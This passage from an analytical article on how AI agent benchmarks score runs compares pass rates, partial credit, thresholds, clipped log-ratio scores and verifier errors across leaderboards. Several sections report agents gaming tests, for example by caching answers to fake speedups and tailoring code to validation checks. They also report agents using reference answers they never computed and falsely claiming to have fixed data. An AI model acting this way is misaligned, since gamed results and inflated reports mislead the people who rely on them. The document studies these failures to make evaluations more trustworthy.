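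Huang and colleagues then moved the bar from 75% to 95% for the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard. The other four configurations test GPT-6 Sol at different levels of effort. The first three columns after the bar use all 19 configurations, and the last two give the pass rates of two configurations that change places. *ρ* is Spearman's rho, and Qwen Code is Alibaba's harness.

| Bar | Runs that pass | *ρ* with mean score | *ρ* with pass rate at 85% | GPT-6 Luna in Codex | GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code |
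|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.916 | 0.974 | 62.3% | 51.9% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.909 | 0.979 | 46.8% | 44.2% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 0.902 | 1 | 29.9% | 32.5% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.823 | 0.942 | 14.3% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.753 | 0.868 | 5.2% | 10.4% |

At the standard bar, pass rate and mean score rank configurations similarly, with a rho of 0.902. One configuration, GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code, accounts for about two-thirds of the squared rank differences. It ranks seventeenth by mean score but ties for eighth by pass rate. Without it, rho would be 0.97.

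GPT-6 Luna in Codex moves the other way, from eighth by mean score to a tie for tenth by pass rate. It resembles Model A in the invented example, and GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code resembles Model B. Their pass rates cross when the bar is between 80% and 85%. The crossing point is uncertain, because at 85% they passed 23 and 25 of the 77 tasks, with only one run per task. But GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code climbs steadily as the bar rises, from a tie for tenth at 75% to a tie for sixth at 95%.

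Such a configuration can come seventeenth by mean score only if its weaker runs score very low. A run fails whether it scores zero or 70%, but a zero lowers the mean much more. Output in the wrong format could cause such low scores.

Pass rates fall quickly as the bar rises because many runs lie close to it. In four of the strongest configurations, 57% of components scored below 5, but 72% of those scored 4. The ranking changes less: with the bar between 75% and 90%, its correlation with the ranking at 85% stays above 0.94. One of the two leading Claude models has or ties for the highest pass rate at every bar. Some of this agreement is automatic, because all the rankings use the same runs and any run that passes at 90% also passes at 85%.

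The lower correlations at 95% are weaker evidence of a real change in order. Only 108 runs pass there, fewer than six per configuration, and two configurations pass none, so chance has a large effect on the ranking.

A modest change in the bar can change which of two settings of the same model has the higher pass rate. With the bar at 75%, GPT-6 Sol in Codex passed 71.4% of the tasks at medium effort and 62.3% at high effort. With the bar at 85%, it passed 28.6% at medium and 39.0% at high. Each difference is seven or eight tasks, so a second set of runs might not reproduce the reversal.

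Removing the minimum score for each component would let only five more of the 1,463 runs pass. This is because a component that scores 2 loses 60% of its weight, so even if every other component is perfect, the run can reach 85% only if that component carries a quarter of the total weight or less.

### A tie on passes and a gap on scores

The consulting benchmark shows how a strict rule can hide differences. Former consultants graded each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. A response counts as acceptable if it has no zeros, averages at least 2.5 and passes at least 80% of the yes-or-no checks. The graded score runs from 0 to 100 and weights the criteria and the checks equally. In its strict version, a zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. The relaxed version omits that rule.

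| Agent | Acceptable | Strict score | Relaxed score | Responses with a zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 15.7% | 61.4 | 61.5 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9% | 52.6 | 57.2 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.9% | 38.5 | 50.2 | 29 of 70 |

The acceptance rates correspond to 11, 9 and 9 acceptable responses, which are statistically indistinguishable. On the strict score, o3 leads Claude by 22.9 points, which is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents differ mainly in how bad their unacceptable responses are, which the acceptance rate does not measure.

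Relaxing the rule about zeros roughly halves every gap between the agents and leaves their order unchanged. Claude gains 11.7 points, while o3 gains almost nothing even though it also had zeros. Clustering again explains the difference. Only seven of o3's responses contain a zero, and each of the five criteria has seven zeros, so the same seven responses must have failed every criterion and had almost no credit to lose. Claude's 62 zeros are spread over 29 responses, about two in each, and those responses would have averaged 28 points without the rule.

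Asthana and colleagues recommend the graded score for research and the acceptance rate for judging whether an agent is ready for production. No agent gave an acceptable response on 45 of the 70 tasks, so the acceptance rate can show that none of the agents was ready, but it is of little use for choosing between them.

### Mean scores and full credit in coding

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* has a median of ten weighted criteria per coding task. It ranks models by mean score but also reports how often a run earns full credit. These results are from October 2026, with five runs per task:

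| Model | Mean score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
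| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Qwen and DeepSeek, whose mean scores are too close to show which is better. DeepSeek's scores vary more between runs of the same task, with an average standard deviation of 13.0 points compared with 10.9 for Qwen. This is consistent with the idea that variation helps a model reach a high threshold, but the evidence is weak because DeepSeek earned full credit in only about 15 runs and Qwen in about 5.

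The effect of run-to-run spread is clearer for the two leading models. The standard deviation of scores within a task is 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 13.6 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore earns full credit at least once on more tasks, while GPT-6 Astra more often earns it on all five runs. Someone who can run an agent several times and check the results could prefer Opus 5.5, and someone who needs the same task to succeed every time could prefer GPT-6 Astra. Their mean scores differ by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 9.7.

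### When a better score still fails

On MyPCBench, a perfect run is one with a score of 1, so an imperfect run can never score higher. Some benchmarks use separate rules for passing and scoring, so a run that fails can score higher than one that passes. In the consulting benchmark, a response with top marks on all five criteria that passes 75% of the checks would score 87.5 but be unacceptable. A response that averages 2.5 on the criteria with no zeros and passes 80% of the checks would score 81.7 and be acceptable.

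This happens often in *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). For all but one of the benchmark's 48 tasks, the researchers took the code from a computer science paper and deleted the part that contains the paper's main contribution, which the agent has to replace. They designed the other task from scratch. A run passes only if the agent's code meets a threshold on every metric and every hidden test case. The final score combines the results into one number on a scale specific to the task.

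For one task on speeding up video generation, the replacement code must take at most 96% of the original's time and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits. For example, the signal-to-noise ratio can drop by at most 0.25 decibels. Code that took half the time but lost 0.3 decibels would fail.

Most runs that beat the original code's final score miss at least one threshold, and some passing runs score no higher than the original. Mang and colleagues fitted a capability index to the results on individual metrics and to how far each run's final score was above or below the original's. The index still ranked the 12 agents in almost the same order as their pass rates did.

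### The case for a strict rule

Partial credit scores the parts of a task separately, but often they have no value on their own. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly but didn't press the final button to request the car. The run scored 0.80 even though the ride wasn't booked.

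A single error can also make otherwise good work dangerous. One task in the consulting benchmark concerns a packaging company's freight costs. If the agent got one revenue figure wrong, its advice would commit the company to investing about €4.5 billion on a false basis, even though the report might meet almost every other criterion.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to software engineering. Its 60 tasks are deliberately vague requests like those senior engineers receive, such as "Make this faster". In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file, but deploying the fix could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The rubric for that task covers whether the agent warns the user before anything goes live.

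The tasks have a median of 22 criteria. An attempt passes if it fully meets every criterion in the two most serious categories, about six per task, regardless of how it does on the rest. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 52.2%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 20% of their attempts. The benchmark also calculates a weighted score with partial credit but doesn't use it for the ranking.

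Heiner and colleagues chose the strict rule because one unsupported claim gives a reader reason to doubt everything else in a report. In one task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it said it had fixed the labeling when known errors remained. Sonnet 5.5 fixed one bug, added checks that exposed the remaining problems and explained what it could not fix without the actual data. A ranking by the amount of repair would favor Opus 5.5, but someone who trusted its report might have trained a model on bad labels.

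This argument depends on choosing the right decisive criteria. A strict rule would reject useful work if it included a trivial criterion, or accept harmful work if it left out a serious hazard. The benchmark also limits the decisive criteria to about six per task, which partly avoids the effect of a long rubric on the pass rate.

### The case for partial credit

A strict rule gives zero both to an agent that nearly finished and to one that achieved nothing. Tasks on iOSWorld have 8.4 criteria on average. When the six models received screenshots and a structured description of the screen, they passed between 10.5% and 51.9% of the tasks, while their average rubric scores ranged from 29% to 81%. Jang and colleagues conclude that pass rates understate what the agents can do. In 23% of the failures by the five strongest models, all from late 2025 and early 2026, the agent stopped early after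 meeting at least two-thirds of the criteria. A user could often finish that work, and a developer would learn that the agent needs to check for remaining steps.

Partial credit is also useful when hardly any run is perfect. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full credit in fewer than 4% of their runs. Their mean scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored significantly higher than the other three.

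*ExpertCrowd-SWE* compares its results with those on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that scores each run as a pass or a fail. The scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by at most 0.9 points on DeepSWE and by up to 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The paper lists partial credit as one likely reason, but calls the comparison "indicative rather than controlled" because the two benchmarks also have different tasks and harnesses.

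When the same runs are scored all-or-nothing, the four models' full-credit rates still range from 3.0% to 26.6%, which suggests that partial credit is not the main reason. DeepSeek is third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but switching to full credit would raise it only to fifth. Task difficulty probably matters more, since the developers selected the tasks to be hard for current models.

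The main weakness of partial credit is that some criteria are easy to meet and worth little alone. When Jang and colleagues sorted 1,090 graded criteria by type, 270 were about opening an app. An agent can earn those points without doing anything the user wanted. The score also depends on how someone chooses to weight the criteria.

ExpertCrowd-SWE uses two kinds of override to limit this problem. If a run fails a "blocker", a requirement that its author considers essential, its score can't exceed a set limit, such as 0.60. If it fails a "gate", such as a requirement to leave the project's own tests unchanged, it scores zero. Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of the runs, and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero.

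These rules lowered Opus 5.5's score the most, by 3.7 points, because its runs had more credit to lose. The paper's published figures imply that the ranking would change near the bottom without the rules, although the paper states that it would stay the same. Adding back the lost points moves Grok 4.6 from seventh place to fifth, at 35.1%, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 34.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33.6%. With the rules in place, the three models are statistically tied.

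## Differences among runs that all pass

Partial credit shows how close a failed run came to passing, but it cannot rank the runs that pass, because they all get full marks. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when results reach the top of a scale and the scale can no longer show which of them is better.

For example, the test for the Terminal-Bench task about a slow database query compares the runtime with a threshold and then discards it. If the threshold were 2 seconds, queries that took 1.9 seconds and 0.1 seconds would both pass, although the second is 19 times as fast. A query that took 2.1 seconds would fail, although it is only 0.2 seconds slower than the first.

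### Keeping the measurements on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks

In November 2026, Dong and colleagues reported the measurements that such tests discard. They re-ran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks of this kind, changing the tests only to print the measured quantity. Four models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) attempted each task three times in the Terminus-2 harness, for 156 runs in total.

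Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied on passes, and only GPT-5.3-Codex differed significantly from them. The tied models differed much more in the printed quantities, such as speedup and error. On the portfolio-optimization task, all of their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two, about the same as the benchmark's reference solution. On pytorch-model-recovery, the three models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all the tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution.

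These are large differences on single tasks, but the evidence for a different overall ranking is weak. Passes alone distinguish three of the six pairs of models, and adding the measured quantities distinguishes a fourth, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*p* = 0.031 after correction for multiple comparisons). That difference is no longer significant when the test uses only passing runs. Each task also had only three runs, so even the figure of 10.9 is a median of three.

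*Accelerate Bench* has more tasks and more agents, with one scored run per task. In November 2026, its 16 agents each produced correct programs on 26 to 32 of the 32 tasks, so correctness hardly distinguished them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra were both correct on all 32, but Sonnet 5.5 saved 67.4% of the original runtime on average and GPT-6.1 Terra saved 37.9%. That gap is far larger than the variation the developers found when they reran two agents.

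The order of two agents can also depend on how much speedup a pass requires:

| Requirement | GPT-6.1 Terra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 tasks | 28 tasks |
| Correct and at least 1.25 times as fast | 24 | 22 |
| Correct and at least 2 times as fast | 8 | 13 |
| Correct and at least 5 times as fast | 6 | 7 |
| Correct and at least 10 times as fast | 1 | 4 |

GPT-6.1 Terra more often delivers a working program with a modest improvement, while Kimi K3 more often delivers a large improvement. Several of these differences amount to only one or two tasks, and the two models ran in different harnesses, so the table is better evidence about pass bars than about the models.

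### Contest programs and the median human

The 40 contests in ALE-Bench come from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. In one, the program has to choose deliveries from a list and plan a short route through them. The best possible answers to these problems are out of reach, so contestants can keep improving their scores (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark converts each program's rank among the human contestants into a performance score and averages these scores across contests.

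By that official average, the top ten of 145 models form three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same ALE-Bench runs as pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the bar. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten formed a single tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but the pass/fail score doesn't measure by how much.

Giving partial credit for performance up to the median human still left the models in one tier. A model that passes 39 of 40 problems gets full marks on those 39, so its average is between 0.975 and 1 whatever partial credit it gets on the last one. The researchers then gave no credit below the median human and extra credit above it. All three tiers returned, which shows that the useful differences between the leading models were above the median human level.

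A graded score that gives credit both below and above the passing threshold also produced three tiers. The third tier is uncertain because there were only 40 problems. But when the researchers resampled the problems, the graded score still produced at least two tiers in 99.6% of the samples, while pass/fail scoring produced only one every time.

### Raising the bar

If too many models pass, a benchmark's developers could set a higher bar. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench by dividing 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. They then counted the tiers among the top ten in each group under different scoring rules:

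| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier models | Tiers, later models | Earlier models with zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at a bar chosen to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Pass at a separate bar for each problem | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Six bars per problem | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
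| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Requiring agents to match the contest winner separates the best recent models, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones then score zero. A threshold that suits the earlier models doesn't separate the best of the later ones. Setting a different threshold for each problem, at the level that half the earlier models reached, doesn't solve this either. A threshold separates only models whose results are near it, so raising the threshold shifts the range that the benchmark can measure but doesn't widen it.

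Using six bars per problem does widen the range, and a continuous score in effect uses every possible bar.

This test has two limitations. The researchers had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 later models, although the result was the same for the 32 whose dates they could verify. They also kept the tasks fixed, whereas harder versions of a benchmark usually add new tasks, which might separate models in other ways.

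A demanding bar also hides differences among the runs below it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, include 18 tasks in which an agent speeds up a software library one part at a time. A step passes only if the output is correct and the speedup exceeds that of the benchmark's reference solution. Of the steps that failed, 88.2% had correct output but were not fast enough. Gemini 4 Argon solved 16.7% of its attempts at these tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 5.6%, but GPT-6 Astra's correct code had the higher average speedup, 4.1 times compared with 3.7. (These are geometric means, and the two models' code was correct about equally often.)

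### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps rising above the reference. Let *J* be the quantity that the test measures, such as runtime. *J*<sub>base</sub> is its value at a baseline, for example the original program, and *J*<sub>ref</sub> is its value for a strong reference solution. They derive the formula as follows:

1. The score should not depend on the unit. Measuring in milliseconds instead of seconds should change nothing, so the score can depend only on the ratio *x* = *J*/*J*<sub>base</sub>.
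2. Credit for successive improvements should add up. If one change halves the runtime and a second halves it again, the credit for both together should be the sum of the credits for each. In symbols, *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).
3. The only continuous functions with this property are logarithms, *f*(*x*) = *k* log *x*.
4. Matching the reference should score 1, which makes *k* equal to 1/log(*J*<sub>ref</sub>/*J*<sub>base</sub>).

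Two limits and a correctness check complete the score:

$$s = G \cdot \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

*G* is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it is not, so a fast program with wrong output scores zero. A result no better than the baseline also scores zero, and the maximum score is 3.

Suppose the original program takes 60 seconds and an expert's version takes 15. An agent that cuts the time to 30 seconds scores log(30/60)/log(15/60) = 0.5, because it halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. An agent that cuts the time to 3.75 seconds has halved it four times and scores 2. The table compares this score with three others, including the share of runtime saved, which *Accelerate Bench* uses.

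| Runtime | Speedup | Pass at the reference | Partial credit up to the reference | Clipped log-ratio | Runtime saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 s | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 15 s | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 7.5 s | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 3.75 s | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 s | 120 | 1 | 1 | 3 (3.45 before clipping) | 0.99 |

The second step of the derivation gives the same credit for cutting runtime from 60 seconds to 30 as for cutting it from 2 seconds to 1. This is a value judgment that a user could reject. Someone who pays for computing time by the second might prefer to measure the share of runtime saved, which gives little extra credit for speedups beyond about ten times.

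Other continuous scores have practical problems. A linear score, which measures the distance from the baseline in the original units, depends too much on a few tasks: on ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total linear score, compared with 11% for the log-ratio. Percentiles depend on which other models are compared, and adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

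The upper limit prevents one task from dominating the average. In one task from SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks about making software libraries faster, the expert's change made the code only 1.001 times as fast. Without a limit, an agent that doubled the speed would score log 2/log 1.001, or about 693. That would add 1.4 points to its average, more than it could get by matching the expert on all the other tasks. With the limit of 3, the task can add at most 3/498, or 0.006.

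The limit of 3 is a convention. It affects 4% of the runs on ALE-Bench, and changing it to 2 or removing it barely changes how well the score agrees with the models' contest ratings. The researchers also state that the tiers stay the same, but their table shows two tiers among the earlier models with the limit and one without it. The stronger argument for the limit is therefore that it protects against tasks like the one above.

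The limit also creates a new ceiling, which runs reach at lower speedups when the reference is weak. On portfolio-optimization, where the reference is only about 1.3 times as fast as the baseline, Opus 5's median speedup of 10.9 would score about 9 without the limit. With the limit, every speedup above about 2.2 scores 3. Dong and colleagues treat frequent clipping of scores to the limit as a sign that a task needs a better reference, and they found frequent clipping on four of the tasks they re-ran. If the portfolio-optimization reference were 8 times as fast as the baseline, Opus 5 would score 1.15 and the other two models 0.13.

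A reference speedup measured on one computer may not hold on another. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the reference solutions' tests on four types of cloud machine. For 87 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, the reference failed the benchmark's validity rule in at least one repetition. Evaluators therefore need to remeasure the baseline and the reference on the machine that runs the agents' programs, as Dong and colleagues did in their re-run.

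### When credit above the reference does not help

The same re-scoring gave mixed results on other benchmarks. The last three columns below show the number of tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | Reference program | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
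| ALE-Bench | Median human | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Expert's speedup | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Human performance | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

Giving runs extra credit for beating the reference separated the models into more tiers on only two benchmarks, ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, which tests agents on speeding up numerical programs. These were the benchmarks where the largest shares of runs beat the reference. The gain on AlgoTune is weak evidence, because the gap between its first- and fifth-ranked models was still hard to distinguish from noise.

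*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Its medals already separate the leading models into four tiers, so there was no ceiling effect for a graded score to remove. The graded score separated the models less well because Kaggle's measures sometimes take extreme values, which add noise to the averages.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also uses pass/fail scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR converts continuous scores into passes at a level that represents human performance. Few of the released runs exceeded that level, so a scale that extended above it would have had little to measure. The released scores also stop at the reference, so Dong and colleagues could not calculate the full graded score.

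On SWE-fficiency, the official score is continuous and has room above the expert, but it produced only one tier, fewer than any of the alternatives. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, chose a continuous score because a percentage of solved tasks would leave little room to compare agents once most of them passed. The problem lies in how the benchmark averages the scores. It divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's to get a ratio *r*, and then takes the harmonic mean:

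$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\ 0.001)}$$

If an agent's change fails the tests, the benchmark treats the code as if it ran at its original speed. On a task where the expert made the code 1,000 times as fast, a failure gives a ratio of 0.001 and adds 1/0.001, or 1,000, to the denominator. An agent that failed this task but matched the expert on the other 497 would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. An agent that reached a third of the expert's speedup on every task would also score 0.33.

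Chen and colleagues found that each agent's ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. When they raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, which limits how much any one task can lower the score, six of eight agents changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, GPT-5 from second to fifth, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, but the averaging problem does not depend on their age. A continuous score therefore needs an averaging method that a few bad tasks can't dominate, as well as room for results better than the reference.

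Extra credit for very good results also increases the reward for exploiting the test. Under pass/fail scoring, a false success scores the same as any other pass, but on the clipped scale it can score three times as high as a run that matches the reference. In Dong and colleagues' re-run, two GPT-5.3-Codex runs passed by exploiting the tests, and their unusual measurements made both easy to spot.

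Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *PERFOPT-Bench* that some agents had achieved extreme speedups by tailoring their programs to the benchmark's validation procedure. While developing their own benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that a program could appear to run an encryption function 194 times as fast by storing its answers to repeated inputs, whereas the reference solution ran it 38 times as fast. They fixed this by changing the inputs slightly on every timed call.

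Many tasks have no natural quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues sampled 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, a tool-use benchmark. None of the sampled tasks had a test that compared a quantity with a threshold, although the samples are too small to rule out such tests in 10% to 15% of each benchmark's tasks. Reports and other documents usually have no single number to optimize either, so a person or an LLM judge has to grade their quality to rank the acceptable ones.

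## Errors in the tests and errors in the quality grades

A pass rate and a quality score for the same runs can also disagree because one of them is wrong.

Such errors do not always change a ranking. Let *p* be the share of a model's runs that really succeed, *a* the share of bad runs that the verifier accepts, and *m* the share of good runs that it rejects. The reported pass rate is then

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)\,a = a + p\,(1-m-a)$$

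If *a* and *m* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the reported rate still rises with *p*. The gaps between models shrink, but their order changes only by chance.

Suppose one model actually succeeds on 60% of its runs and another on 55%, and the verifier rejects 5% of good runs and accepts 15% of bad ones. The reported pass rates are then 63% and 59%. If the verifier instead accepts 30% of the second model's bad runs, perhaps because its mistakes are harder to detect, that model's reported rate rises to 66% and it ranks first. A ranking therefore depends less on the size of the errors than on whether they favor some models over others.

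### Maintainers who would reject passing code

In March 2026, METR published a study of what software maintainers think of code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes by five models. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and decided whether they would merge each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

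The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, all merged years earlier, and would have merged only about 68% of them. METR treats this rate as the best a model could expect and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a 34% merge rate becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below pass rates, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

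METR's intervals understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 human repairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 17 and 30 points. But this uncertainty doesn't affect the order of the models, since METR divides all their merge rates by the same number.

The order matters most among the three strongest models, which passed the tests almost equally often:

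| Model | Tasks passed, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 |

METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. It also found that Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, an improvement that barely appears in their pass counts, which differ by three tasks. METR does not report a rank correlation between passing and merging. With five models, the correlation would be statistically significant only if the two rankings were identical or exactly reversed.

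The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and not all of these reasons point to an error in the tests. The tests should have caught any change that did not fix the issue or that broke other code. But they were not designed to check style, so passing code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions was not an error. GPT-5's weakness is mostly in style, so its pass rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much of its code a project would accept.

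The opposite error, in which tests reject good code, seems rare in this sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that failed the tests, across 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one issue.

METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covers one harness and only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they usually rely on, the issues were old, and some reviewers may have recognized the human repairs. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

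### What stronger tests do to a leaderboard

Researchers can also look for test errors by writing better tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran the new tests on each agent's code and on the human repair, and two of the researchers reviewed any case where the results differed.

In one task, Seaborn, a plotting library, had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test covered only data in which both the *x* and *y* values were missing. One agent's code passed that test but stopped with an error if only an *x* value was missing.

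Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, even though professional developers had screened the benchmark. They also found that the software for reading test results sometimes got a test's name wrong when the log entry ran over two lines, so the benchmark could not check that test properly. Together, the two problems had let 169 faulty changes pass.

The corrections changed 11 of the 45 ranks on the Verified leaderboard of December 2024 and 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite. Amazon's Q Developer agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Q Developer lost seven passes and devlo lost three, so they tied at 53.6%.

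The reshuffling was smaller than these counts suggest. No agent on the Lite leaderboard moved more than three places, and Kendall's tau between the published rankings before and after the correction is about 0.97. The agents' scores ranged from below 1% to 48%, so small corrections could swap only agents with similar scores.

The leading agents' scores are now much closer together, and similar corrections change their order far more. Dong and colleagues re-scored the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified as of September 2026, using results from SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the benchmark's tests. The stronger tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's previously passing changes, with a median of 17.7%. Kendall's tau between the leaderboards before and after the correction was only 0.51.

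The correction reversed eight of the 18 pairs of neighboring agents whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. This happens because neighbors on this leaderboard started only one or two passes apart. By a rough calculation, two agents with 390 passes each will typically end up eight or nine passes apart if each loses 17.7% of them at random. The reversals are therefore weak evidence of which neighbor is better.

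The correction separates large groups of agents better than individual agents. It reduced the number statistically tied for first place from 23 of 30 to five, but the 18 that dropped out of the tie remained almost indistinguishable from one another.

The tests also slightly favored some agents. The share of passes that the stronger tests rejected varied between agents by about two percentage points more than chance would explain. For an agent that passes 78% of the tasks, those two points equal about 1.6 points of pass rate, which is several times the typical gap between agents ranked next to each other.

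Stronger tests of this kind catch only false passes, not false failures. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, in which about one in six failed runs should have passed. No one has released false-failure rates for individual agents, so the effect of these errors on the ranking is unknown. In simulations where every agent had the same rate of false failures, no two agents next to each other in the ranking became distinguishable.

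### Passes that do not survive a second check

A recorded result can be wrong even if the tests are sound. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) studied saved runs of five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They reran the benchmark's own grading code on the 97 tasks that they could regrade.

For each model, regrading changed between two and nine recorded passes to failures, and one or two recorded failures to passes. The models had only 15 to 24 recorded passes each, so these are large shares. Randomness in the grading code does not explain the differences, because grading the same output five times always gave the same result. However, a mismatch does not show which of the two verdicts is wrong. The original pass could have been correct if, for example, the saved files were incomplete.

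Sediqin and colleagues also traced where the correct answers came from. They flagged a run if a value in its answer matched the reference but the agent had neither computed it nor obtained it from a legitimate source. This happened in 1 of 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and in 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so counting these runs as passes clearly favors some models over others. In total, they flagged 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, passing or not, and confirmed every one by hand. A flagged pass is weak evidence of skill, though it does not show that the agent intended to cheat.

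Two further checks asked whether the agent had falsely claimed success and whether five repeated runs gave consistent results. On the 50 tasks with repeated runs, fewer than a quarter of the recorded passes cleared all four checks:

| Model | Recorded passes | Passes that cleared all four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 |
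| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| All | 84 | 19 |

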